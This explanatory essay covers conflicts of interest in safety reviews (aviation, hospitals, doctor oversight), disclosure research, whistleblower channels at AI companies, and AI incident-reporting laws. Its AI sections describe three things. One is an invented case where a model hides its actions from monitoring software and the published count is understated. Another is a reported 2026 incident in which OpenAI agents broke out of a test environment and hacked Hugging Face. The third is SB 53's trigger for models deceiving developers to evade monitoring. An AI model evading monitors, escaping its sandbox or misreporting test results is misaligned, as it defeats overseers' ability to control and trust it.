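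The NTSB's chairman, Jim Hall, asked the research organisation RAND to examine the board's accident investigations. In *Safety in the Skies*, Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues (2000) concluded that the party system worked well under most circumstances, despite conflicts of interest that could damage an investigation or appear to. They recommended strengthening the system, partly by using more independent experts from universities and government laboratories. A board of that size probably could not have managed without the manufacturers.

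The NTSB can punish a party to an investigation that breaks the rules. It removed Tesla from a crash investigation in 2018 for releasing information early. In June 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to investigative information about a panel that had blown out of a 737 in flight, after the company discussed the investigation with reporters, but it let Boeing remain a party. These sanctions work against parties that disclose too much, because the NTSB can see public statements, but it is much harder to notice that a party has withheld a study.

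Having the NTSB write the report itself seems to protect the findings. The FAA was a party to the investigation of the 2025 collision over the Potomac, but the NTSB still named the FAA's failures in the probable cause.

### Who may not collect a hospital's reports

American hospitals can send privileged reports to a Patient Safety Organization (PSO). An insurer running a PSO could use the reports to decide which doctors to drop, and a licensing board could use them to decide whom to punish. The federal rule therefore bars some bodies from becoming PSOs. A PSO cannot be a health insurer or part of one, according to the copy of the rule on CustomsMobile. Organisations that license or accredit hospitals, enforce health regulations or run a compulsory reporting system are also barred, although they may set up a separate unit as a PSO under extra restrictions.

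A hospital company, by contrast, may own a PSO. According to Health Information & the Law, the PSO must then certify that its mission does not conflict with the rest of the parent organisation, accept limits on sharing staff and describe the parent's authority over its work. Every PSO must also hold contracts with at least two different providers in each 24-month period.

The rule requires a patient safety organization (PSO) to tell the health secretary about any other financial, contractual or reporting relationship it has with a hospital whose reports it handles, and to disclose if it is not run independently of that hospital. The secretary reviews each statement and makes findings on it (GPO, 2011).

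A case in Illinois tested the ban on regulators. In 2012 an appeal court refused to make the pharmacy chain Walgreens give the state's licensing department its reports of medication errors by particular pharmacists, because Walgreens had prepared them for a PSO. As Congress intended, pharmacists could report errors without the licensing authority reading the reports. But the company knew about the errors, and the regulator could not learn of them from those reports. The ban does not apply to the employer, which has its own stake if the errors came from having too few pharmacists on duty.

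### Replacing the responsible officer

In Britain every organisation that employs doctors, such as an NHS hospital trust, must appoint a "responsible officer". This is a senior doctor who makes sure that colleagues have regular appraisals, investigates concerns about them and, where appropriate, refers them to the General Medical Council (GMC). The job usually goes to the medical director, who is also a manager.

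*The Medical Profession (Responsible Officers) Regulations 2010* (2010) require the organisation to appoint a second responsible officer for any doctor with whom the first has a conflict of interest or "an appearance of bias", so the doctor does not have to prove that the officer is biased. The second officer must also be free of conflicts, and takes over all the first officer's responsibilities for that doctor.

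NHS England's *Responsible Officer Conflict of Interest or Appearance of Bias* (2014), which the service updated in 2018, lists the ties that may count:

- marriage, partnership or a family relationship, now or in the past;
- a close financial or business relationship;
- a third party, as when the officer has had an affair with the doctor's spouse;
- a known and long-standing breakdown of the professional relationship, such as a grievance upheld against the officer;
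- a management role that gives the doctor power over the officer, as when the doctor is the chief executive.

An open grievance or investigation is not enough by itself to get a doctor a new officer. This prevents a doctor under suspicion from replacing their officer by filing a complaint, but it also leaves a doctor with a well-founded complaint under the officer they complained about until the hospital decides the grievance.

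The hospital also appoints the replacement, after asking for advice from the officer's own responsible officer, who works at regional or national level. The new officer has to come from outside the hospital but will "necessarily rely" on its appraisals and other internal processes. If a hostile manager has shaped the doctor's file, even an impartial outsider will be relying on that file.

The case of Martyn Pitman, an obstetrician in Hampshire, shows how little the rule covers. In May 2021 he filed a grievance that criticised his hospital's chief medical officer, who was also his responsible officer. Within days she chaired a meeting of the hospital's professional standards group about him. The group concluded that his relationship with senior management had broken down, and she wrote to the chief executive raising the possibility of dismissal and citing the grievance as a sign of the breakdown.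 The chief executive was hearing the grievance when she received the letter. She continued to hear it and rejected it.

Pitman later lost a claim that the hospital had mistreated him for whistleblowing. In *Mr M Pitman v Hampshire Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust*, the Employment Tribunal accepted that the medical officer had decided to call the meeting before the grievance arrived and was acting on concerns from several colleagues. On the conflict of interest, the tribunal relied on the training material for responsible officers, under which an unresolved grievance is a reason not to appoint a replacement. It also accepted the chief executive's evidence that she had no conflict, because she understood conflicts to mean money, family or personal relationships.

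The tribunal was ruling on whistleblowing and stressed that it was not deciding whether Pitman's dismissal was fair. Even so, it interpreted the guidance generously for the hospital. The guidance concerns who should oversee a doctor's fitness to practise, but the tribunal applied it to a meeting about whether Pitman should keep his job. Few people outside the hospital would expect someone named in a grievance to judge the complainant fairly, even if that person may well be able to.

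A tribunal in Birmingham took a stricter view of a medical director, Dr Rosser, who chaired the disciplinary panel for an eye surgeon, Tristan Reuser. Reuser had let an untrained manager hold an instrument during urgent surgery after a nurse refused to help. Months earlier, Rosser had approved Reuser's exclusion from work over a separate allegation that Rosser ought to have known was false. The tribunal found that Rosser was not sufficiently independent. In *University Hospitals Birmingham NHS Foundation Trust v Mr T Reuser* (2020), the Employment Appeal Tribunal upheld the decision that Reuser's dismissal was unfair.

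On the day of the dismissal, the hospital also referred Reuser to the GMC. The referral included Rosser's statement that Reuser had not been involved in any whistleblowing, although Reuser had raised concerns about nursing support five months before. The GMC took no action, but Reuser waited 11 months to hear that. In a follow-up Employment Tribunal judgment in November 2020, *Mr T Reuser v University Hospitals Birmingham NHS Foundation Trust*, the judge declined to find that Rosser had deliberately misled anybody. The judge blamed a predisposition against the surgeon and a lack of care, and held that whistleblowing was not the main reason for the dismissal.

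In its October 2025 guidance, the GMC tells responsible officers to consult one of its advisers before referring a doctor, except in urgent or high-profile cases. Its referral form includes a question about whether the doctor has raised any concerns about patient safety. The adviser is a useful outside check, but the question helps only if the officer answers it correctly, which did not happen in the Birmingham referral.

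### Competitors on the committee

Timothy Patrick was a surgeon in Astoria, an Oregon town of about 10,000 people with one hospital. In 1973 he turned down a partnership in the Astoria Clinic and opened a competing practice. Most of the hospital's doctors worked for the clinic. They largely stopped dealing with him and sent patients to surgeons as far as 50 miles away.

In 1979 a partner in the clinic complained about Patrick's care of a patient, and the case went to the state's medical board. Another partner, who sat on the board, chaired the investigating committee and drafted a letter of reprimand, which the board withdrew when Patrick went to court. Two years later, at the request of a third partner, the hospital began proceedings to end Patrick's privileges. The doctor who had made the original complaint chaired the hearing, and the panel's members refused to answer questions about their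 bias. Patrick resigned before they reached a decision.

A jury found that the clinic's doctors had broken antitrust law, and the judge tripled its $650,000 award. An appeal court saw substantial evidence of bad faith but overturned the verdict because Oregon law required hospitals to carry out peer review. In *Patrick v. Burget* (1988), the US Supreme Court unanimously reinstated the verdict. It held that private reviewers could share the state's immunity from antitrust law only if state officials actively supervised them, and nobody in Oregon's government had the power to overturn a hospital's decision about a doctor's privileges.

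Congress had already acted. The Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986, which came too late to apply to Patrick's case, protects reviewers from damages if they:

- reasonably believe that they are improving the quality of care;
- make a reasonable effort to find out the facts;
- give the doctor notice and a fair hearing;
- reasonably believe that the facts justify what they do.

Courts presume that reviewers met these conditions unless the doctor proves otherwise. The Act also describes a hearing that will count as fair, in which nobody on the panel is "in direct economic competition" with the doctor. That restriction would have disqualified the chairman in Astoria. It does not apply to whoever makes the complaint or opens the case, and a hospital that holds a different kind of hearing can still argue that its procedure was fair.

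Courts have since held that the reviewers' motives hardly matter. In 2004 a jury awarded more than $360 million to Lawrence Poliner, a Dallas cardiologist whose hospital had temporarily restricted his work. A federal appeals court overturned the award in 2008. It applied an objective test, under which a restriction that was reasonable on the facts kept its immunity even if the reviewers disliked him.

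There is a good argument for this immunity. Every doctor who loses privileges can point to a competitor, and few colleagues would agree to sit on a committee if each decision might bring a ruinous lawsuit. Christopher Duntsch's hospitals let him go quietly despite having this immunity, which suggests they might have done even less without it. But the protection is strongest in cases where outsiders have the most trouble telling what happened. A review driven by a personal grudge often produces the same file as one prompted by poor care, because the grudge determines whose cases the committee opens, and any surgeon has some bad results.

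### One programme with two roles

Physician health programmes in the United States deal with doctors who may have addictions or mental illness. North Carolina's programme, a non-profit created by the state's medical society and its licensing board, assessed such doctors, sent them for treatment and monitored them afterwards. Doctors who refused to cooperate could expect to be reported to the board.

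The state auditor, Beth Wood, published a performance audit of the programme in April 2014. Her staff found no case in which it had abused its power, but they found that abuse could go undetected, because doctors who disputed an assessment had no impartial person to appeal to and neither the board nor the society checked the programme regularly. The programme also let the same treatment centres assess doctors and then treat them, so a centre could earn money by finding a doctor ill. Wood called this an appearance of a conflict of interest, which is fair, since her staff had not shown that any centre had exaggerated an illness for money.

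The programme had no written criteria for choosing centres, so it could not show why it sent a particular doctor to a particular centre. It also relied mainly on centres outside the state, which added to the doctors' costs. Both problems were bad management more than corruption.

The centres had a financial interest in one answer and the programme had an interest in being right, even if nobody disliked the doctor or competed with him. A separate assessor, paid the same whatever the result, would have removed the financial interest at little cost. Auditors in Gujarat similarly reported more truthfully once the plants they audited stopped choosing and paying them.

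### Managers who review their own decisions

After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, Congress ordered an independent review of Boeing's safety culture. The FAA convened 24 experts from government, industry and the unions. They surveyed employees, interviewed more than 250 people and issued a report in February 2024 with 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

Boeing had several channels for reporting safety concerns, and the panel found that employees were unsure which to use and when. Some doubted that Speak Up, the company's preferred channel, would keep them anonymous. The panel was also troubled that managers could investigate concerns from within their own chain of command. If an engineer reported that her manager's schedule was making the work unsafe, that manager or the manager's boss might judge whether she was right.

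The panel also looked at the Boeing employees who approve designs and inspect aircraft on the FAA's behalf. Boeing had reorganised their supervision, which the panel thought had reduced the opportunities for interference. But it found that retaliation remained possible, because the company could still affect their pay and their position in the order for furloughs.

### Which ties the rules reach

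| Arrangement | Money | Hierarchy | Friendship or hostility | Rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP committee | Each side keeps its interest | Bosses should not overrule members | Not covered | Used as a check |
| NTSB parties | Insurers and plaintiffs kept out, manufacturers let in | Parties have no authority over the board's staff | Not covered | Used as a check |
| PSO rule | Insurers barred, other ties disclosed | Regulators barred, limits on a parent company | Not covered | Not covered |
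| Responsible officers | Close business ties | Covered if the doctor manages the officer | Family, partners and long-standing breakdowns | Covered only if it has become a breakdown |
| 1986 Act's model hearing | Direct competitors barred from the panel | Not covered | Not covered | Direct competitors barred from the panel |

Financial ties and formal authority are the easiest to write rules about, because contracts and organisation charts record them. Only the British rule covers friendship and hostility, and it requires evidence as visible as a marriage or an upheld grievance. It would probably not cover two surgeons who trained together and regularly play golf.

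None of the rules covers reviewers' stake in their own earlier decisions. The Birmingham medical director had approved the surgeon's exclusion before he chaired the panel, and Boeing's managers might have set the schedule that an engineer complained about. Deciding in favor of the person who complained would mean admitting their own mistake. A reviewer can be in this position without any financial interest in the result or social ties to the people involved.

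The rules also don't cover institutional loyalty or career hopes. An FAA inspector may want a job at an airline, and a doctor may depend on the person under review for referrals. Cooling-off periods help only after an inspector has changed jobs, not while the inspector is still considering it.

### Whether disclosure makes up the difference

When rule-makers can't remove a conflict of interest, they often require people to disclose it. Experimental results are mixed on whether disclosure reduces bias, and one of the best-known experiments found that it increased it.

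Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked people to estimate the value of a jar of coins that they could see only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had inspected the jar closely sent them suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate and others when it was high. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average, and those paid for high estimates suggested about $20. When the estimators were told of the conflict of interest, the conflicted advisers suggested about $24. The estimators discounted the advice too little and earned less than those who had been told nothing. The researchers thought advisers exaggerated to make up for the expected discount, and perhaps felt freer to do so once the estimators had been warned.

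Disclosing a conflict of interest can also put pressure on the person who receives the advice. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that people trusted advice less after an adviser disclosed a conflict but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing would imply that the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from a third party or when people could decide in private.

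These games had small stakes, and the advisers were not professionals with reputations to lose. John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) ran a more realistic trial at a medical journal, *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. They randomly chose whether reviewers saw the authors' conflict-of-interest statements, across 3,041 reviews of 1,480 manuscripts. The statements had no detectable effect on the reviewers' ratings. The trial concerned the authors' interests, not the reviewers' own, but the result is discouraging for anyone who expects experts to correct for a conflict once they know about it.

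Disclosure works better when people can still avoid the conflict. In the experiments in *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), advisers who could choose whether to accept a conflicting incentive were more likely to refuse it if they would have to disclose it. A PSO faces a similar choice when deciding whether to take on a consulting contract with a hospital. Its disclosure statement also goes to a health secretary who can remove it from the official list, whereas the estimators in the coin experiment had no other adviser to turn to.

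## Where can someone inside a frontier AI company take a concern?

An employee who thinks her company has misreported a safety test can go to the company's own hotline, a state attorney general or the European Union's AI Office. She can also consult a lawyer, or ask an outside expert a question through a support group for AI insiders. Most of these channels have opened or changed since 2024. None of them offers what NASA offers pilots, a recipient who understands the technology, cannot punish anyone and works under a regulation that keeps reports out of enforcement.

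Suppose a researcher tests whether a new model will hide its actions from the software that monitors it. The model does so in 11 of 200 runs, but the company's published safety report gives the number as 2. Her director tells her that a bug spoiled the other nine runs. She has read the logs and thinks he is wrong, though she isn't certain, and only three other people worked on the test. (This is an invented case.) These are her main options in December 2026:

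| Channel | Who receives the concern | Is her name protected? | What the receiver can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company hotline | Usually the company's compliance staff | She can often stay anonymous, but colleagues may guess | Correct the report, discipline staff, tell the board |
| California Attorney General's hotline | State officials, who refer calls to other agencies | Confidential during the initial review | Sue the company |
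| New York Attorney General's portal | State officials | She can stay anonymous | Investigate and sue |
| EU AI Office's online tool | Officials who supervise the makers of general-purpose models | She can stay anonymous | Demand information, which can lead to a fine |
| Third Opinion | A support group, then an expert | She can stay anonymous | Give an opinion |
| Whistleblower lawyer | Someone who works for her | Confidential | Advise and represent her |

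### What changed after 2024

According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems*, Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI agreements barred former employees from ever criticising the company, and that those who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned. After some pushback, OpenAI said it would release past employees from these agreements. Anthropic said it would not enforce its own past agreements against people who raised safety concerns.

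The "right to warn" letter from AI company employees followed in June. AI News' *AI pioneers turn whistleblowers demand safeguards* lists its four demands, which are that companies stop using non-disparagement clauses to silence staff, set up an anonymous process for raising concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts, let staff discuss risks in public, and not retaliate against people who publish confidential information after other routes have failed.

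Companies have made the most progress on the first demand and part of the second. There has been little progress on the fourth in the United States, where California's new law does not explicitly protect someone who goes public, even in an emergency. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee who signed the letter, gave the company credit for dropping the agreements but warned that employees might still fear "being fired and sued for damages", The Financial Gazette reported in *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on 'serious risks' of AI*.

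### Company hotlines

People usually try their employer first. A campaign post, *Call on AI Companies*, cites data from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays awards to people who report financial wrongdoing. Three-quarters of the recipients had first tried to raise the matter inside their organisation. Their employers presumably failed to fix the problem, so the figure is weak evidence of how often internal reports work.

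At OpenAI, the researcher could make a spoken or written report through the Integrity Line, which the company's compliance team manages. In its Raising Concerns Policy, OpenAI (2026) states that it cannot access the technical data that would identify an anonymous reporter. Compliance staff can still send her questions through the line, which anonymous reporting usually makes difficult.

The next step depends on how the compliance team classifies her report. If it looks like misconduct, which includes intentional breaches of OpenAI's policies on safe testing, the company aims to acknowledge it within two business days, check for conflicts of interest and assign an investigator. She should get an update within 30 days. If it looks like an "AI safety concern", compliance staff and technical experts ask whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They can pass the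 matter to senior leaders, an internal safety group or a committee of the board. OpenAI says this second process is not a formal investigation.

The researcher's report describes misconduct if her director deliberately left out nine bad runs, and a technical disagreement if he honestly thought the runs were invalid. Somebody has to investigate to find out which, so choosing the gentler process at the start could decide the matter. OpenAI has a fair reason for having that process, because people disagree in good faith about whether a model is safe enough to release, and an investigator can't settle that. But a dispute about which runs were valid is narrower, and an independent person who reads the logs might well settle it.

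Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published commitments on testing and safeguards. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a group that supports insiders at AI companies, notes that the reporting policy does not cover other misconduct, which Anthropic handles under policies it had not published at the time. Anonymous reports go through NAVEX, an outside company that runs hotlines. AIWI reads the policy as also letting research partners and organisations that evaluate Anthropic's models use the channel, and these groups have few other protections.

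In July 2025, AIWI's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025) identified OpenAI as the only frontier company with a public whistleblowing policy. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI were among those without a public one. DeepMind still had no public policy that November and had not explained why, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). Google's public code of conduct bans retaliation and sets out reporting channels for employees and its extended workforce. Google also gave details about investigations, deadlines and confidentiality in its response to the institute's survey.

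These companies may well run decent channels. But Google's survey answers don't bind it as a published promise would, and a prospective employee of Meta or xAI has less information. AIWI's campaign had some effect on OpenAI, the one company that had already published its policy. AIWI and a group of experts assessed the 2024 policy and gave their findings to OpenAI's leadership. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) rates the expanded version as the most comprehensive among frontier companies.

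### When the accused is an executive

Suppose the researcher learns that a senior executive, not her director, decided to leave out the nine runs. OpenAI's conflict check should keep that executive from investigating the complaint, but OpenAI mentions the check only for misconduct, so it might not apply if the compliance team treats her report as a safety concern. OpenAI describes no separate route for complaints about its leaders. The investigator discusses the findings with human resources and others, then reports to "the appropriate manager" to agree on an outcome. If the complaint concerns the chief executive, no manager is senior enough to fill that role. The company may tell the board's audit committee if the allegation is serious enough.

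Under the 2024 edition of Anthropic's scaling policy, reports went to an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the company promised a way to take a report about that officer to the board instead. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published no whistleblowing policy of this kind that outsiders could check.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires the largest developers to share disclosures from their anonymous channel, and their responses, with officers and directors at least once a quarter. This requirement does not apply to an officer or director whom the disclosure accuses, so the law doesn't force the company to hand a complaint to its target. It doesn't determine who investigates, or whether the investigator reports to the accused. British hospitals, by contrast, must bring in a replacement from outside if the doctor who oversees a colleague has a conflict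 of interest.

### What California's law protects

SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it puts extra duties on "large" ones with annual revenue above $500 million. In January, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identified only two covered companies from public information, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI counted as large. The law probably covers more companies now because bigger models have come out this year.

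The law covers the researcher's complaint well. Companies may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. If the published figure breaks that rule, California's general whistleblower statute already protects her, as it does any employee who reports a violation of the law. She doesn't have to prove the violation, only to have reasonable cause to believe it occurred. The company's best defence would be that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, and her director's story about the bug would matter to that defence.

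A colleague who thinks the report is accurate but the model is dangerous has a much harder case. Only a "covered employee", one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", is protected for reporting a danger that breaks no law. The danger must also come from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. That incident must involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping control.

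California's law does not make clear who counts as a covered employee. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the phrase could mean only part of a safety team, or could include anyone who works on information security, since stolen model weights can count as a critical safety incident. A court may have to decide. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who is eligible for protection. The institute also notes that the law does not cover contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models. It finds the law's threshold for danger strange, because a danger that might kill 49 people would not qualify, whereas New York protects reports of significant danger to even one person.

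Large developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously, and must update the reporter every month on the investigation and the company's actions. For reports of catastrophic danger, these updates would fill a gap in OpenAI's policy. For safety concerns, that policy promises only to follow up and to tell the reporter when the review has ended.

Anonymity may not help the researcher much, because only four people worked on the test and her director could easily guess who sent the report. The institute expects companies to be able to identify the senders of many reports, especially if only a few people can use the channel, and SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid companies from trying.

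If a company punishes an employee for reporting a concern, she can sue. Under California's *SB 53*, once she shows that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. A judge can block the retaliation while the case continues, and has to consider the chilling effect on her colleagues. The state's own penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for publishing a misleading safety statement.

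### Whom the state can send

If the researcher calls the California Attorney General's whistleblower hotline, the office will refer her call to the appropriate government authority for review and possible investigation, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations. The statute behind the hotline requires officials to keep a caller's identity confidential during that first review. SB 53 adds no confidentiality rules of its own for reports to the state, which the Institute for Law & AI considers a weakness.

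The office also needs someone who can read the logs. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* argues that officials must be able to understand a report about a dangerous model, test whether it is true and decide what to do. It notes that the office had announced it was hiring an AI expert. One expert would help, but an official who doubted the director's explanation would probably still have to ask people at other AI companies or the evaluators who work with them.

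The Attorney General also lacks a clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law, so an employee who reports a lawful danger may be protected from retaliation by her employer while nobody acts on the danger.

### The first year in practice

There are no official figures yet on how many people have reported concerns under SB 53. Beginning on 1 January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish an annual report with anonymised totals of the covered employees' reports that the office has reviewed. The report will leave out anything that would expose an employee or a trade secret, and with so few covered companies it may not be very informative.

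In the best-known case of 2026, OpenAI fired three safety employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October. Two of them had worked on the investigation of an attack in July, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of the attack. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. The three say that OpenAI punished them for speaking up about safety or for working with outside researchers. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing any of its intellectual property.

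OpenAI says the employees it fired broke clear rules on sensitive information. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* reports that a company spokesperson said an internal investigation had confirmed this. The article also quotes Congressman Greg Casar promising to send OpenAI a demand for transparency. OpenAI has not said publicly what information it thinks the employees shared, so outsiders can't tell whether it fired them for leaking secrets or because they were inconvenient.

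Either way, the dispute shows that protection doesn't clearly extend to outside experts. OpenAI's policy tells staff they are always free to report to government bodies such as regulators, law enforcement and Congress, but it lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. SB 53 similarly protects reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. If the researcher took her logs to METR, the non-profit best able to judge whether nine runs were invalid, neither OpenAI's promise nor SB 53 would clearly protect her. She would be safer sending them to a government official, even one who might not understand them.

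The three warned that their dismissal was having a chilling effect on former colleagues. That is likely but hard to measure. OpenAI says it agrees with their recommendations and remains committed to outside evaluators.

California subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) asked anyone with information about such incidents to come forward. On 16 November the state sued, alleging that OpenAI had endangered the public and broken the law against unfair business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The attack was already public knowledge, so the lawsuit is poor evidence that staff are using the hotline or that their reports lead to action.

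### New York, Europe and Congress

In September 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a secure portal that accepts anonymous complaints, according to the local news article *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push* warned companies to expect complaints from contractors and former employees too.

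On 17 November James set up an AI enforcement unit. According to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026), it will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, a New York law on frontier developers that takes effect on 1 January 2027, and supply technical expertise to other investigations. This may help New York officials judge a report like the researcher's. However, James can also take companies to court, so her portal is part of an accountability system.

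The European Union has gone further in protecting people who report concerns. Its AI Office, which supervises the makers of general-purpose models, opened an online whistleblower tool in November 2025. People can use it to report suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act and answer the office's follow-up questions anonymously. The EU's general whistleblower directive began to cover breaches of the Act only on 2 August 2026, so for the tool's first eight months, people could use it without the directive's protection.

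The directive covers more people than California's law. OpenAI's European terms extend protection to former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers and shareholders, among others. They also allow someone to go to the press in some circumstances, for example if the authorities failed to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent, so the fourth demand of the 2024 letter has made some progress in Europe.

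A researcher in San Francisco could send her report to the EU's AI Office, which could act on it if her company offers the model in Europe. But she may have little protection if the company fires her for it. California's SB 53 names the state's Attorney General and federal authorities as protected recipients but no foreign regulator, and a European court would struggle to get a Californian employee her job back.

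The United States has no comparable federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and Congressman Jay Obernolte introduced a companion bill in the House. The act would protect contractors as well as employees, and would cover reports of a substantial and specific danger even when nobody has broken a law. The Institute for Law & AI judged that the bill met almost all of its criteria for whistleblower laws. It also noted that such bills appeal to people who dislike other AI regulation. Obernolte, for example, led the push for a proposal to override state AI laws.

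If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again. Federal law can override SB 53, so if Congress overrode state laws before passing the bill, Californian employees could lose their new protections with no federal replacement in place.

### Asking an expert before reporting

A researcher who isn't sure she is right about a bug can use Third Opinion, a service built by AIWI. She submits a question through Tor, a network that hides where a message comes from, and leaves out confidential information. AIWI helps her choose experts, contacts them and passes their answers back, so she can learn whether to worry before she accuses anyone. AIWI developed the idea with a former insider at a frontier lab, according to *Launching Third Opinion*.

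The experts' identities are less clear. *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments*, which AIWI published under its earlier name, OAISIS, calls them "trusted, independent experts" and says that the service vets the questions. *Third Opinion*, AIWI's public account of the service, doesn't name them, which is understandable, since the companies might put pressure on them. But an employee who uses the service needs to know whether AIWI would reject an expert who holds shares in her company, used to work there or depends on it for research access. AIWI's main safeguard appears to be that she helps select the experts, which only works for ties she already knows about.

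The expert also sees none of the evidence. He can tell her how often such a bug spoils a test and what to look for in the logs, but not whether it spoiled these nine runs. The service is therefore useful for deciding whether to report, but a poor substitute for an investigation. AIWI has published no figures on how many people it has helped.

She can also hire a lawyer. This is probably her best first step, because her own lawyer owes a duty to her, while her company's lawyers owe theirs to the company. AIWI connects insiders to attorneys it has vetted and to sources of funding. According to AIWI's *AI Companies*, older whistleblower organisations, such as the Government Accountability Project and The Signals Network, supported its campaign for published policies. People who work with established support groups can ask those groups to bring in AIWI's experts for technical advice, according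 to AIWI's *Contact Hub*.

### Would a licence help?

If the director did falsify the figure, his company can fire him and the state can fine the company, but nobody can stop him from running safety tests at another developer the following month. No authority licenses AI engineers. A licensing authority could bar him from the work, and could require his colleagues to report him, as doctors must report dangerous colleagues. The researcher could also refuse to sign a misleading report because she would lose her licence, which is easier to tell a director than that she disagrees with him.

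The American council that writes engineering licence exams offered a software engineering exam from 2013 to 2019, then dropped it after only 81 people had taken it. Few engineers had any reason to get the licence because most employers did not require it, so an AI licence would need legal backing.

The authority would also need to know what good practice is. Surgeons broadly agree on how to place a screw in a spine, but AI researchers have no settled rule on when a failed test run counts as invalid. The people qualified to write such a rule or to judge the director would come from the same few companies and the groups that work with them.

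The greater harm would be to people who speak up. OpenAI says the three former employees mishandled sensitive information. If they had held licences, the company could have referred them to the authority, and they might have spent years defending their right to work anywhere in the field. Managers could also threaten people with referral, as happened to the doctors who raised concerns about Lucy Letby.

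A narrower rule would license only the person who signs a company's published safety report. That person would be accountable for its contents, while everyone else could report problems without putting a licence at risk. But the company would still choose and pay the signer, and could fire them.

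## Which AI failures must companies report to governments?

Under California's SB 53, a frontier AI developer must report to the state any failure that kills or injures someone, causes catastrophic damage, or shows that a model has deceived its developer in a dangerous way. New York and Illinois will impose similar duties in January 2027, with shorter deadlines. The European Union's list is longer and includes serious cybersecurity breaches. The US federal government asks companies to share much more than any state requires, including near misses, but no federal law on AI requires them to.

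| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| What companies must report | Deaths, injuries, catastrophic damage, dangerous deception by a model | Critical safety incidents, using California's definition of catastrophic risk | The same events as California | Deaths, serious harm, disruption of critical infrastructure, serious cybersecurity breaches |
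| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the Attorney General | The EU's AI Office |
| What the receiver can do next | Review it and pass it on | Write rules and enforce parts of the law | Sue, through the Attorney General | Demand documents, test models, impose fines |

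### California's four triggers

SB 53 calls a reportable event a "critical safety incident". The text published by the California Legislature lists four kinds:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves), and a death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
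- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The last kind does not count if it happened in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour. A catastrophic risk, as in the law's whistleblower rules, involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

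Under these definitions, if someone stole the weights of the world's most capable model and nobody got hurt, SB 53 would not require the company to report it. The invented model that hid its actions in 11 of 200 test runs would not count either, because the test was designed to find out whether it would hide them. This exception for evaluations is sensible, since otherwise companies would have to report to the state every test that detected deception. The invented engineer's weekend internet connection falls far below the reporting threshold.

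A company must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), California's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The report to Cal OES must give the date, why the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. It does not have to explain the cause or what the company has changed since, which are the details other developers would most want.

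Members of the public can also report incidents through the confidential portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Cal OES must review reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review those from the public.

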